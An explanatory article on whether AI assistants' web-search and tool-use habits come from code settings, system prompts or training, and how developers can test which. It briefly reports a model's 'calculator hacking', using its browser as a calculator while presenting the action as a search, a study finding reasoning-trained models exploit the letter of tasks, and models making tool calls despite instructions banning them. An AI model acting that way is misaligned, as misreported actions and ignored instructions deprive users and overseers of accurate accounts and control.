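# Are an AI model's web-search and tool-use habits programmed or learned, and how can developers tell?

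## How a tool call works, and what "programmed" and "learned" can mean

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model can only produce text, so it relies on ordinary software around it to search the web, run a program or send an email. Each thing this software can do at the model's request is called a tool. A tool call is structured text that the model produces to request that the software run a tool, such as web search, and return the result.

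Assistants have tool-use habits, some of which are hard to explain. An assistant will probably search if asked for today's weather in New York, and will probably answer directly if asked for the boiling point of water. But *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude, includes a sample response in which Claude looks up the birth date of Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. The same guide lists established facts among the things Claude answers directly, so it isn't clear why Claude searched for this one.

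The user may have asked for a search, but the sample omits the user's message. A hidden instruction may have required the model to check all dates. Training may have left Claude inclined to look up anything about a named person, or a software setting may have forced the search. A developer who wanted fewer searches would need to know which of these was the cause to know what to change.

### One search from start to finish

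The developer's software first sends the model a request containing the user's message, a description of each available tool and, usually, a system prompt. The system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. Each tool description gives the tool's name, purpose and inputs, and sometimes advice on when to use it. The model receives all of this as text. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* explains that the company's system inserts the tool definitions into the system message, in a syntax the model has been trained on. The word "scaffold" means everything in the prompt except the user's request: role instructions, tool descriptions and the template for writing a call.

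The model then either answers in ordinary text, without searching, or produces a tool call. In the Shannon sample, it wrote a sentence announcing a search, followed by a structured block with the tool's name and the query "claude shannon birth date".

No search has run yet. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own." Software has to read the block, run the search and put the results into the conversation. The developer's application does this for tools the developer wrote, and Anthropic's servers do it for Claude's web search. The model then receives the conversation again, with its call and the results added, and generates either an answer or another call. Anthropic expects one to three searches for a question about a single fact, and ten or more for research that compares several things. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without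 another call, or when the software reaches a limit and stops it.

The response normally includes every call and its query, so a developer can count and read the searches. The developer can't read the reason for a search in the same way, because the step that produced the search took place inside the model.

### Why the same request can give different behaviour

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. In some models, a single draw decides between answering and calling a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's small open model, which opens each tool call with a special marker. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model's reply to a coding task starts with either that marker or plain text, so the probability of a call is the probability that the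 marker comes first. This averaged about 0.85 over 200 coding tasks with neutrally worded requests, but fell to 0.004 when the request asked the model to discuss or explore the code. A model that first writes a sentence, as in the Shannon sample, or reasons at length makes this choice later, after the tokens it has already written have changed the probability of a call.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. If *z* is the raw score the model gives a token and *T* is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose a request has a 0.85 probability of producing a call at temperature 1, and everything else is treated as one alternative. The odds of a call are then 17 to 3, and there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one of ten runs has no call. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which raises the probability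 of a call to 0.97. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the call should happen every time.

In practice, even temperature 0 leaves some variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending a larger Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different completions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with one token and 8 with another. The cause was rounding. A busy server processes more requests together than a quiet one, and the size of the group changes the order in which the chips add numbers. This slightly changes the rounded results, which can decide between two almost equally likely tokens. When the engineers kept the order of the arithmetic constant, all 1,000 completions matched. The experiment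 involved no tools, but the same effect should be possible when a model is almost equally likely to call a tool or answer directly. Developers also can't always lower the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

The variation is easy to see when models use tools. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 tasks at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. The most consistent models averaged 1.6 different tool sequences per task, and the least consistent averaged 3.3. Vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, produced more variation than precise ones.

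Pooled results vary much less than single runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, ran its whole test three times on each of two models and found standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points in the overall success rates. Those figures measure success, not the choice to call a tool, but they suggest that a habit is best described as a rate over many requests. One screenshot of an odd search shows that the behaviour is possible, but is little evidence of how often it happens. The call rate is the share of requests on which a model makes at least one tool call. It differs from the average number of calls per request. A model that searches on one request in ten, but then searches twenty times, has a call rate of 10 per cent and an average of two calls per request.

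### What sets the probabilities

The probability that a model calls a tool depends on the text it is given and on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed when the model is used.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. OpenAI, for example, lists publicly available information from the internet among the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document but has not been trained specifically as an assistant.

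All later training is called post-training, and it takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. If the examples show a search call after questions about share prices, the model becomes more likely to search after such questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If attempts that include a search tend to score better, the model searches more often, without anyone having to show it when to search.

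The prompt, by contrast, does not change the model's weights and affects only the conversation that contains it. A person writes the instructions in a system prompt, much as they would write code, but the model's tendency to follow them is learned in training.

A model's learned default is how readily it calls an available tool when the prompt has no instructions about when to use it. Defaults differ between versions of the same product. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Sonnet 5 calls tools more readily than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and that Sonnet 5 calls them less readily when developers disable its thinking.

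### Five possible origins of a habit

"Programmed or learned?" is too coarse a question for a system like this. A search habit can begin in at least five ways.

1. Code enforces it. OpenAI gives developers a setting that can require a tool call or rule one out, and Anthropic lets them cap the number of searches in a turn. An assistant that searches even when the user types "hello" may be running under a requirement of this sort.

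2. The prompt asks for it. OpenAI advises developers to state in the system prompt when to use each tool and when not to. A travel company might tell its assistant to check every fare online before quoting it.

3. Developers trained it on purpose. When OpenAI (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach them when to use tools as well as how. Its example was a question about California's summer energy use, for which the model can search for utility data and then write code to build a forecast. Anthropic reports deliberate training too, on thousands of successful runs with its own tools for jobs such as file editing, though it describes the benefit as more reliable calls and not as better timing.

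4. Post-training produced it and nobody planned it. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company describes "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator and presented the action as a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, a term for behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. The label points to post-training, but OpenAI does not name the reward responsible there. Side effects of this kind are plausible on other grounds: *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate at which models exploit the letter of a task.

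5. It carries over from pre-training. In text written by people, words such as "latest" and "current price" often stand near accounts of someone looking something up. A model might bring that association with it and be quicker to search when those words appear, even if no later training rewarded the link. This example is hypothetical, and a real case would be hard to establish, since post-training may have strengthened or weakened whatever the base model began with.

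Only the first of these is programming in the ordinary sense. The second is a mixture, for the reason given above. The last three all change the same weights, and a finished model contains no record of which stage of training set each weight.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

People often call a puzzling habit "emergent", by which they may mean either that nobody wrote it down as a rule or that nobody intended it.

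o3's readiness to search is emergent only in the first sense. OpenAI used training rather than a list of questions that deserve a search, but it intended to produce the behaviour and advertised the result. Calculator hacking, by OpenAI's account, is emergent in both senses. A habit can also follow from a written rule and still be unintended. For example, a developer might write an instruction to verify every name, and the assistant might then start searching for the user's own name, which the developer never wanted.

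The two meanings are easily confused in public disputes, such as the one over Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views. A company that says it never programmed a behaviour has denied only that a rule exists. A critic who shows that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour has not shown whether the developers intended it. Establishing their intent requires records of what they were trying to do, because experiments on the finished model cannot settle it.

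### What it means to cause a habit

Experiments can settle questions of cause, given a definition that they can test. A part of the system causes a habit to the extent that changing that part alone changes the call rate. Write *r*(*C*, *S*, *W*) for the call rate on a fixed set of requests with code *C*, scaffold *S* and weights *W*. The effect of replacing the scaffold with another one, *S*′, is

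*r*(*C*, *S*, *W*) − *r*(*C*, *S*′, *W*).

For the Shannon search, a developer could send the same question a few hundred times with the system prompt and a few hundred times without it, then compare how often the model searches in each case. The difference depends on what, if anything, replaces the removed text. Deleting an instruction to search will usually have a smaller effect than replacing it with an instruction not to search.

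*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research behind OpenAI's post, applies this logic to whole models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a real conversation, keep it unchanged up to a user's message, and have a new model write the next reply. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, and they conclude that auditing such replies would have caught it before release. Swapping models this way can show that the weights contribute to a behavior, but it replaces all the weights at once, so it cannot separate the effects of pre-training from those of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

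Changing only one part is also hard. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use was 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between their test set-up and the live product. The model was the same in both, so something in its surroundings apparently raised the rate about twentyfold.

A tool call can depend on several parts, each of them necessary. In experiments on Qwen3-8B, Gong and colleagues removed the template for writing a call and left the rest of the scaffold alone. The average probability of a call on neutral requests fell from 0.85 to less than one in a million. When they kept the template but reworded the request as one for discussion, the probability fell to 0.004. Either change alone removes nearly all of the habit, so the two drops add up to almost twice the original probability. The weights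 are necessary too, since a model that had never learned to use such a template would be unlikely to produce the marker. The searches therefore can't be divided into a percentage that comes from the prompt and a percentage that comes from training. If a developer deletes one line of the system prompt and the searches stop, that line was a real cause, and so was the learned tendency it acted on. Measuring how such causes combine requires ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what depends on it.

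## Rules set in code outside the model

A developer can find some causes of a search habit without running an experiment, by reading the settings in the software around the model. These settings work the same way however the model was trained. Anthropic's web search tool combines them with a learned choice. Anthropic tells developers that Claude decides when to search, based on the prompt. The developer's settings control whether Claude has the tool, how many searches it can make in a turn and which websites the results can come from.

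### Whether the model has a search tool

Developers reach Claude through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the model. To allow searches, they add web search to the list of tools in the request. If they leave it out, Claude never calls it, whatever the user asks.

Defaults can hide the choice of which tools a model has. Claude Managed Agents, a service that also manages the conversation history, has web search switched on unless the developer turns it off. Developers can also leave some of the choice to the model. OpenAI's tool search feature lets them hold back rarely used tools until the model looks for them. If an assistant with this feature never calls a tool, the model may never have loaded it. The log can help show whether this happened, because it records attempts to find tools separately from calls to them.

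Other settings change how a search works but not whether the model calls the search tool. OpenAI lets developers restrict web search to pages it has already cached or indexed, and *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a similar OpenAI option for organisations with strict data rules. The results may be out of date, so a user whose assistant misses that morning's news could easily conclude that it had not searched, even though the log shows a search.

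### Limits on the number of searches

Anthropic's `max_uses` setting caps the number of searches in a single turn. If the cap is five and Claude requests a sixth search, the API returns the error code `max_uses_exceeded` instead of running it. The response still has the status code for success, 200, so a developer who monitors only failed requests will miss the error. Failed searches also count towards the cap, so a log may show four successful searches, one failed search and then the `max_uses_exceeded` error.

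If searches are capped at five per turn, a chart of searches per turn shows many turns at exactly five and none higher, instead of the usual gradual decline. The chart can't show that Claude requested another search after reaching the limit, but the error code does. The cap lowers the average number of searches per request but not the call rate. It might explain why a research answer seems unfinished, but not why an assistant searches for things it already knows.

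A paused turn can also look like a search cap. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that the API sometimes pauses a long turn and marks the response `pause_turn`. The developer's program has to send the paused response back before Claude can continue. If it doesn't, the searches end partway through without a `max_uses_exceeded` error.

Newer versions of the tool make searches harder to count. Claude can write a short program that runs searches and filters the results before Claude reads them. The response lists these searches by default, but developers can choose to leave them out, and then anyone counting searches in the response will find too few.

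By contrast, OpenAI's `max_tool_calls` sets one limit for all built-in tools together, and the system ignores any further attempts, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. Calls to another built-in tool could therefore use up the limit before the model searches the web. The limit may not always work as described. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports setting a limit of 5 for a deep research model and often seeing more than 100 completed web search events. Some of these may have been page openings, which OpenAI logs as the same type of item as searches. This is one person's report, but it is a good reason to compare the logs with the settings.

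### Which websites the results can come from

Anthropic lets developers give either a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, and rejects a request that contains both. An entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com, but an entry for docs.example.com covers only that part of the site. OpenAI accepts up to 100 domains in a list.

These filters can look like a learned preference. An assistant that cites only government websites may have learned to favour them, or its developer may have blocked all other sites. A large log can help distinguish the two, because a learned preference would probably leave a few results from other sites and a filter would leave none. If a filter is too narrow, searches succeed but return no results.

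Models can narrow their own searches too. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking adds "site:" to its queries to restrict them to trusted domains. This restriction appears in the query the model wrote, not in the developer's settings.

### Forcing or forbidding a call

The most direct control is a setting called `tool_choice`. Anthropic gives it four values: `auto` leaves the choice to Claude, `any` requires a call to one of the tools, `tool` requires a call to a particular tool, and `none` prevents tool calls. OpenAI has equivalents and also lets developers limit the model to some of the tools in the list. Google Cloud's *Class Mode (2.7.0)* describes Google's version, which includes a mode that restricts the model to calling functions the developer has declared.

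Anthropic forces a tool call by "prefilling" the reply. The API writes the opening of the call at the start of Claude's message, and Claude continues from there. This happens regardless of how likely Claude was to start a call itself, so the call rate is 100 per cent, whether the user says "hello" or asks about share prices.

A call rate of 100 per cent doesn't prove that code forced the calls, since a strict instruction in the system prompt or a set of test questions that all need fresh information could have the same effect. The text before the call is a better clue. When the API forces a call, Claude writes no explanation first, even if the user asks for one. Anthropic adds that forced calls also skip Claude's thinking, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In the Claude Shannon example, the response begins "I'll search for when Claude Shannon was born", so this setting did not force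 the search. A call with no text before it is weaker evidence, since Claude can also start with a call when nothing forces it to.

A response log with no tool calls is harder to interpret, because it looks the same whether the developer forbade the tool or never supplied it. The developer has to check the request to find out which.

Anthropic's newest models no longer accept forced tool calls. Claude Fable 5 accepted them, but Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists their removal as a change that can break existing programs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same restriction, which also applies to Claude Opus 5.5. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to different companies' models, says forced calls were removed because thinking is always on in Fable 5.1 and a forced call would skip it.

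As a replacement, Anthropic suggests leaving `tool_choice` on `auto` and naming the tool in the instruction. This moves the control from code into the prompt. The model may still call the tool almost every time, but the call is no longer guaranteed. If an application occasionally skips the call after such an upgrade, this change is a likely cause.

### Searches that run before the model answers

Some systems search before every answer, so the model doesn't decide whether to search. OpenAI offers web search through two interfaces. In the Responses API, the model can choose whether to search. In Chat Completions, a search always comes before the answer. OpenAI now recommends Chat Completions for search only to developers who need to preserve an existing integration. An application that moves from Chat Completions to the Responses API may therefore stop searching on easy questions. The two interfaces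 can also use different models, so a before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of the interface.

Google once offered a mixture of code and learned judgement. It uses the term "grounding" for basing an answer on search results. In a feature called dynamic retrieval, Google had Gemini give each prompt a score between 0 and 1 for how much it could benefit from a search. The developer then set a threshold. If *s*(*x*) is the score for prompt *x* and *t* is the threshold, the rule was roughly

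search if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*.

A prompt with a score of 0.4 would lead to a search at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Google specified that a threshold of 0 meant always searching and a threshold of 1 meant never searching. A trained model produced the score, but the developer set the threshold in code, so the developer could change how often searches ran without changing the model's weights. If the developer did not specify a mode, Google ran a search every time.

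According to Google Cloud's *Ground with Google Search*, only Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 supported this feature. In the current version, the developer turns on search, and the model determines whether a search would improve the answer and writes the queries. Google records these queries in the response and, for Gemini 3 and later models, charges for each one.

### Routers that choose the model

An assistant that appears to be one model may use several. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a system that chooses which model answers each message, though Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request,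 such as "think hard about this".

The router was separate from the models that wrote the answers, but it was also trained. OpenAI continuously updated it using signals such as which answers users preferred and when they switched models manually. A programmed rule switched users to a smaller version of each model once they reached a usage limit.

Routing affects search habits because the models behind a product search at different rates. Search Engine Land reports that ChatGPT's default experience triggers fewer searches and uses fewer queries, while GPT-5.4 Thinking often sends more than ten queries for one response. If a share *p* of requests goes to the reasoning model, the call rate for the whole product is

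*r* = (1 − *p*) *r*(fast) + *p* *r*(reasoning).

Suppose the fast model searches on 20 per cent of requests and the reasoning model on 60 per cent. If the router starts sending 30 per cent of requests to the reasoning model instead of 10 per cent, the overall search rate rises from 24 to 32 per cent. Users would notice more searching, although neither model had changed. In practice, each model's search rate could also shift, because the new routing changes which requests each model receives.

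Developers can check for this by recording which model produced each response. Users of a finished product have less evidence. SALT.agency, a marketing agency, captured two labels that ChatGPT attaches to messages in the browser. The agency says one records how ChatGPT classified the message and the other records where any search results came from. The labels are evidence that something classified the message, but they can't show whether a trained router or a handwritten rule did so.

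### When a measured rate includes the effect of code

People who measure an assistant's habits can add their own controls without making this clear. cloro, a company that sells data collected from AI search products, reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT searched the web for 80.5 per cent of responses. But the company's software used a hint in the web address to turn search on, and it treated any answer without a search as a failure and tried again. All the questions were also commercial, such as requests for product recommendations.

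In August, cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study* (2026) repeated the work without the hint or the retries. ChatGPT searched for 86.5 per cent of 310 responses to commercial questions, but for only 0.9 per cent of 324 responses to informational ones, such as what a raccoon is. The January figure was therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT searches in general. We can't tell how much the hint contributed, because cloro had not kept the original questions. The January rate was well below 100 per cent even with the hint, so the hint probably acted as a request and not as a forced call.

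The large gap in search rates between the two kinds of question rules out a setting that forces a search on every message, but it does not show that the model decided when to search. A trained router could produce the same gap, and so could a few lines of code that start a search whenever a message contains a word like "best" or "price".

### Why code rarely explains the query

Even when code forces a search, the model usually writes the query. In Google's example, Gemini might respond to a question about the Euro 2024 football tournament by searching for both "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and "Spain vs England Euro 2024 final score". The developer's setting makes these searches possible, but it doesn't explain their number or wording.

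Code can supply part of a tool call or change its results. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in details that their software already has, such as an order number. It also suggests combining functions that always run one after the other. An application built this way may always log two actions together, even though the model asked for only one. Anthropic lets developers supply a user's approximate location, which could explain why someone who never mentioned San Francisco gets search results about it.

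A narrow domain filter can also affect later queries, because the model may try again with different words if the first search returns nothing useful. The developer's code then helps explain the second query, but the model still produces the new wording. If an assistant keeps adding one person's name to its queries and no code inserts it, the cause must be the text the model received, its weights or both.

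## Instructions in the system prompt and tool descriptions

When code doesn't explain a search habit, the next place to look is the text the model receives. That text is much easier to investigate than the weights because a developer can edit it and resend the same requests.

In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) counted 6,471 tokens of instructions for the search tool alone in the prompt for Claude 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. He worked from a leaked copy because the prompt Anthropic publishes leaves out the tool descriptions. Some of the leaked rules specify how many tool calls Claude should make, such as two to four for a simple comparison, ten or more for a detailed report, and at least five for a complex request that includes "deep dive" or "comprehensive". If a user asked for a deep dive and Claude ran five searches,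 it was probably following a written rule.

### Why an instruction influences a model without binding it

If a developer sets `tool_choice` to `none`, the model can't call a tool. A written instruction not to call tools changes the probability of a call, but no software checks whether the model complied.

Anthropic tells developers that they can use the system prompt to make Claude search more readily or answer directly more often, but that they should use `max_uses` to enforce a limit. The difference between guidance and enforcement matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* provides a block of instructions for agents that handle money, including one never to send a payment. It says the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and recommends that a person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

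A simple model shows how uneven the influence of one instruction can be. Suppose an instruction to search multiplies the odds of a search by *k*. If the probability of a search was *p* without the instruction, it becomes

*kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

If an instruction multiplies the odds by *k* = 20, a probability of 40 per cent rises to 93 per cent, and 5 per cent rises to 51 per cent. But for a request such as "hello", a probability of 0.1 per cent rises to only 2 per cent. Real instructions won't multiply the odds equally for every request. Still, the same sentence can greatly change a model's behaviour on borderline requests and barely affect it on others.

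Written rules can also conflict. Anthropic told Claude 4 to search immediately for time-sensitive topics, yet Willison lists "what's the latest news" among the leaked prompt's examples of requests that should never lead to a search. Which rule the model follows depends on its training and the wording of the user's request, rather than on the order of the rules, as it would in a program.

### How Claude's search instructions changed

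Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3.7, from early 2025, told the model to answer most questions from its own knowledge. If a search might help but the need wasn't obvious, the model was to offer one and wait for the user to agree. The Claude 4 prompt told the model to search immediately when a topic was time-sensitive or the user asked for current information, but still told it to answer directly and offer a search when the need was unclear.

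The next large change came in April 2026. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the two prompts that Anthropic published. Under the newer prompt, if a tool could resolve an ambiguity or supply missing information, for example by searching or checking a calendar, Claude should use it before asking the user. Claude should also look for a suitable tool before saying it lacks a capability.

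*Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt*, an unconfirmed leak on an anonymous website, includes an instruction to search before "EVERY factual question about the present-day world" instead of answering from memory and offering to check. If the text is genuine, Anthropic reversed the Claude 3.7 rule in just over a year.

These comparisons don't show that the new prompts made Claude search more, because each prompt arrived with a new model. In the notation used earlier, both *S* and *W* changed. With Opus 4.7, the two changes may have had opposite effects on tool use. Anthropic told users of its coding tool that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more, in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), published on the day of the release. The chat app's new prompt encouraged tool calls in a model that apparently made fewer of them by default, so users of the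 app could have seen more searches, fewer, or about the same number.

A developer who writes their own prompts can separate the two effects by running both prompts on both models and comparing the four call rates.

### Instructions as evidence of earlier habits

Willison suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to, just as one can often infer from a warning sign that somebody once did something very stupid. On this reading, an instruction is evidence that the model had learned the opposite habit. The instruction to use tools before asking would mean that Claude had been asking too often.

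Opus 4.7 fits this idea, but the link is an inference, because Anthropic's remark about fewer tool calls concerned its coding tool, not the chat app. Claude Fable 5.1 is a clearer case, because Anthropic describes both the habit and the instruction meant to correct it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that when the effort setting, which controls how much work Claude puts into a response, is low, this model is less likely than Fable 5 to call a search tool and more likely to answer from memory. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to search whenever a question centres on a name that Claude doesn't confidently recognise or that comes from a fast-moving field such as AI. Claude should search even if it knows something about the name, because partial knowledge can make an outdated answer sound authoritative.

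Anthropic wrote this instruction for a model that searched too little. Someone who found it in a leaked prompt might wrongly conclude that the model looks up every name it sees.

Deleted instructions are also evidence, though they are harder to interpret. Anthropic dropped a line from the Opus 4.7 prompt that told Claude to avoid words such as "genuinely", and Willison presumes that the new model no longer overused them. He had checked two similar deletions in 2025. The Claude 3.7 prompt told the model to count letters one by one and to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before answering, and the Claude 4 prompt dropped both instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry", both in the app and through the API. But it failed a modified riddle about a surgeon who is explicitly the boy's father, even after Willison put the puzzle advice back into its prompt. These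 informal trials, of one question each, show only that an instruction can disappear either because training fixed the problem or while the problem remains.

Many instructions have nothing to do with past misbehaviour. The Claude 4 search instructions repeatedly forbid long quotations, which probably reflects legal caution as much as anything Claude had done. The Opus 4.7 instruction to look for hidden tools seems to relate to a new feature of the chat app. Anthropic removed a reminder of who the US president was after newer training data made it unnecessary. Willison's reading is a good source of hypotheses, which a developer can test by removing an instruction and seeing whether the old habit returns.

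### The When2Tool study

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well short instructions control tool use. It introduces a benchmark, When2Tool, in which every task comes with a suitable tool but only some tasks need it. The paper tests six open models: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion.

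The benchmark has 18 environments, each with its own kind of task and simulated tools. A model may need a tool because a calculation is too large, it lacks a fact, or a procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. For example, an easy knowledge task is to name the capital of France, while a hard one is to give the "coolant class" of Taskforce Nimbus-73, an invented detail that appears only in the tool's data. Without tools, the models correctly answered an average of 69 per cent of easy tasks, 54 per cent of medium tasks and 16 per cent of hard tasks.

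The main test used 2,250 tasks from the 15 environments without chains of dependent steps. Each model worked under five prompts. One made tool use mandatory, one gave no instruction about when to use tools, one allowed tools only if necessary, one called them expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, and one banned them.

With no instruction, the models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls, or roughly 0.9 to 1.9 per task. These averages count every call, including repeat calls on the same task, and one environment requires two calls to find an answer. But the models also called tools often on easy tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three-quarters of easy tasks without tools. Nothing in the prompt told it to do this, so the behaviour is a learned default. Sun and colleagues say all six models overuse tools, but that description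 fits Qwen3-1.7B less well. It made 864 calls on the same tasks but could solve only 37 per cent of easy tasks without tools, so many of its calls were probably useful.

The table gives the number of calls and the share of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | No instruction | Only if necessary | Use sparingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 calls, 93.7% | 2,175 calls, 93.5% | 1,020 calls, 77.3% |
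| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 calls, 94.1% | 2,394 calls, 93.5% | 1,912 calls, 93.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 calls, 83.1% | 3,988 calls, 84.4% | 3,431 calls, 84.2% |

Telling a model to use tools only if necessary changed very little, removing an average of 0.06 calls per task across all six models. The largest relative change was in Qwen3-4B, which made about an eighth fewer calls. The instruction may have little effect because the model still judges what is necessary, as it did without the instruction.

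Instructions to use tools sparingly affected models very differently. Qwen3-14B made fewer than half as many calls, and its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, from the same family, made a fifth fewer calls and lost less than one point. Llama-3.3-70B also made about a fifth fewer, and its accuracy rose slightly.

On average, this instruction removed 0.46 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, or 11.1 points on hard tasks. Sun and colleagues divided the accuracy lost by the number of calls removed per task and got 11.3 points on easy tasks and 31.5 on hard ones. Some of this gap is built into the benchmark, since skipping a tool on a task that needs one will nearly always produce a wrong answer. The number of calls removed is a better test of the models' judgement. The models dropped 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, so they favoured the calls they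 needed, but not by much. Sun and colleagues slightly overstate this when they describe the reduction as indiscriminate.

Tests that ban tool use give the clearest evidence that a model may not follow its instructions. Qwen3-32B still made 451 tool calls when told not to use any tools. In a separate test of 450 three-step chained tasks, Llama-3.1-8B made 639 calls under the ban, more than the 595 it made when asked to use tools sparingly.

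Instructions could also lead to too few tool calls. When the researchers asked each model to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, the Qwen models avoided some unnecessary calls, but the Llama models almost stopped calling tools. They wrote that they intended to make a call, then never produced a valid one. Llama-3.3-70B made no calls at all on the main test, even under the prompt that made tool use mandatory.

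### What the models' internal activity revealed

The models might have chosen badly because they had no information about which tasks needed a tool. To test this, Sun and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) at the last token of the prompt, before it wrote anything. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the model would fail the task without a tool. They used 900 tasks to train the probe and the other 2,250 to test it.

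The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on the six models. They still scored between 0.83 and 0.91 on medium tasks alone, which suggests they weren't merely telling easy tasks from hard ones.

Sun and colleagues show that a simple classifier can detect from a model's internal activity, before the model starts writing, whether it needs a tool. They conclude that the models already know when they need tools and fail to act on it. That goes further than the evidence, because a model doesn't necessarily use all the information a classifier can find in its activity.

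The researchers used the probe's prediction to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Averaged over the six models, this cut tool calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by 1.7 points. The best prompt with a similar loss of accuracy cut calls by 4.2 per cent. The added sentence had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B, which made between 2,804 and 2,976 calls across the probe thresholds the researchers tried. When they instead supplied the opening characters of an answer or a tool call, the total ranged from 366 to 3,609.

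The probe also predicted the need for a tool better than the models' own written reasoning did. Anthropic recommends that developers testing tools have the model write out its reasoning before each call, partly to learn why it does or doesn't call particular tools. That reasoning can suggest what to test next, but the When2Tool results suggest that it may not reliably explain the model's choices.

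### How the same instruction works on newer models

These results are compatible with Anthropic's statement that developers can steer searching through the prompt, since a single sentence more than halved Qwen3-14B's calls. Removing only the unnecessary calls is harder, and Anthropic doesn't promise that. More careful wording might help. Sun and colleagues cite Wu and others (2025), who cut calls by up to 70 per cent by repeatedly revising instructions and tool descriptions together. However, that work aimed to make necessary tool use more efficient, not to decide whether a tool was needed.

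The six models in the study are also much weaker than the best current ones. The main evidence about the best models comes from companies' developer guides, which usually give the direction of a change but no measurements.

Some developers wrote forceful prompts because earlier Claude models called tools too rarely. Anthropic warns that the same prompts may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 call tools too often, and suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". It adds that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes excessive calls.

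Anthropic gives two reasons for the change: the newer models respond more strongly to the system prompt, and they are more proactive by default. In the simple model above, the stronger response raises *k* and the greater proactivity raises *p*. A developer can check the default behavior by running the new model without the instruction. If it already calls the tool often enough, the instruction is unnecessary.

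Opus 4.7 reversed the trend by calling tools less often, and Anthropic advised developers who wanted more calls to explain when and why to use each tool. A developer who softened an instruction for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 might therefore have needed to strengthen it for Opus 4.7 in April. Sonnet 5 then used tools more than its predecessor.

Effort settings complicate these comparisons. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, the model uses tools substantially more at high effort in coding and multi-step searches. So the number of searches can change while the prompt and weights stay the same. Keeping the setting at "high" across an upgrade doesn't solve this, because Anthropic says the same effort level produces different amounts of thinking in different models.

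Newer models may also apply instructions more narrowly. Sonnet 5 follows them literally, especially at low effort, and doesn't extend a rule from one item to another. If a travel company tells it to check air fares online, it may not check hotel prices unless the company asks for that too.

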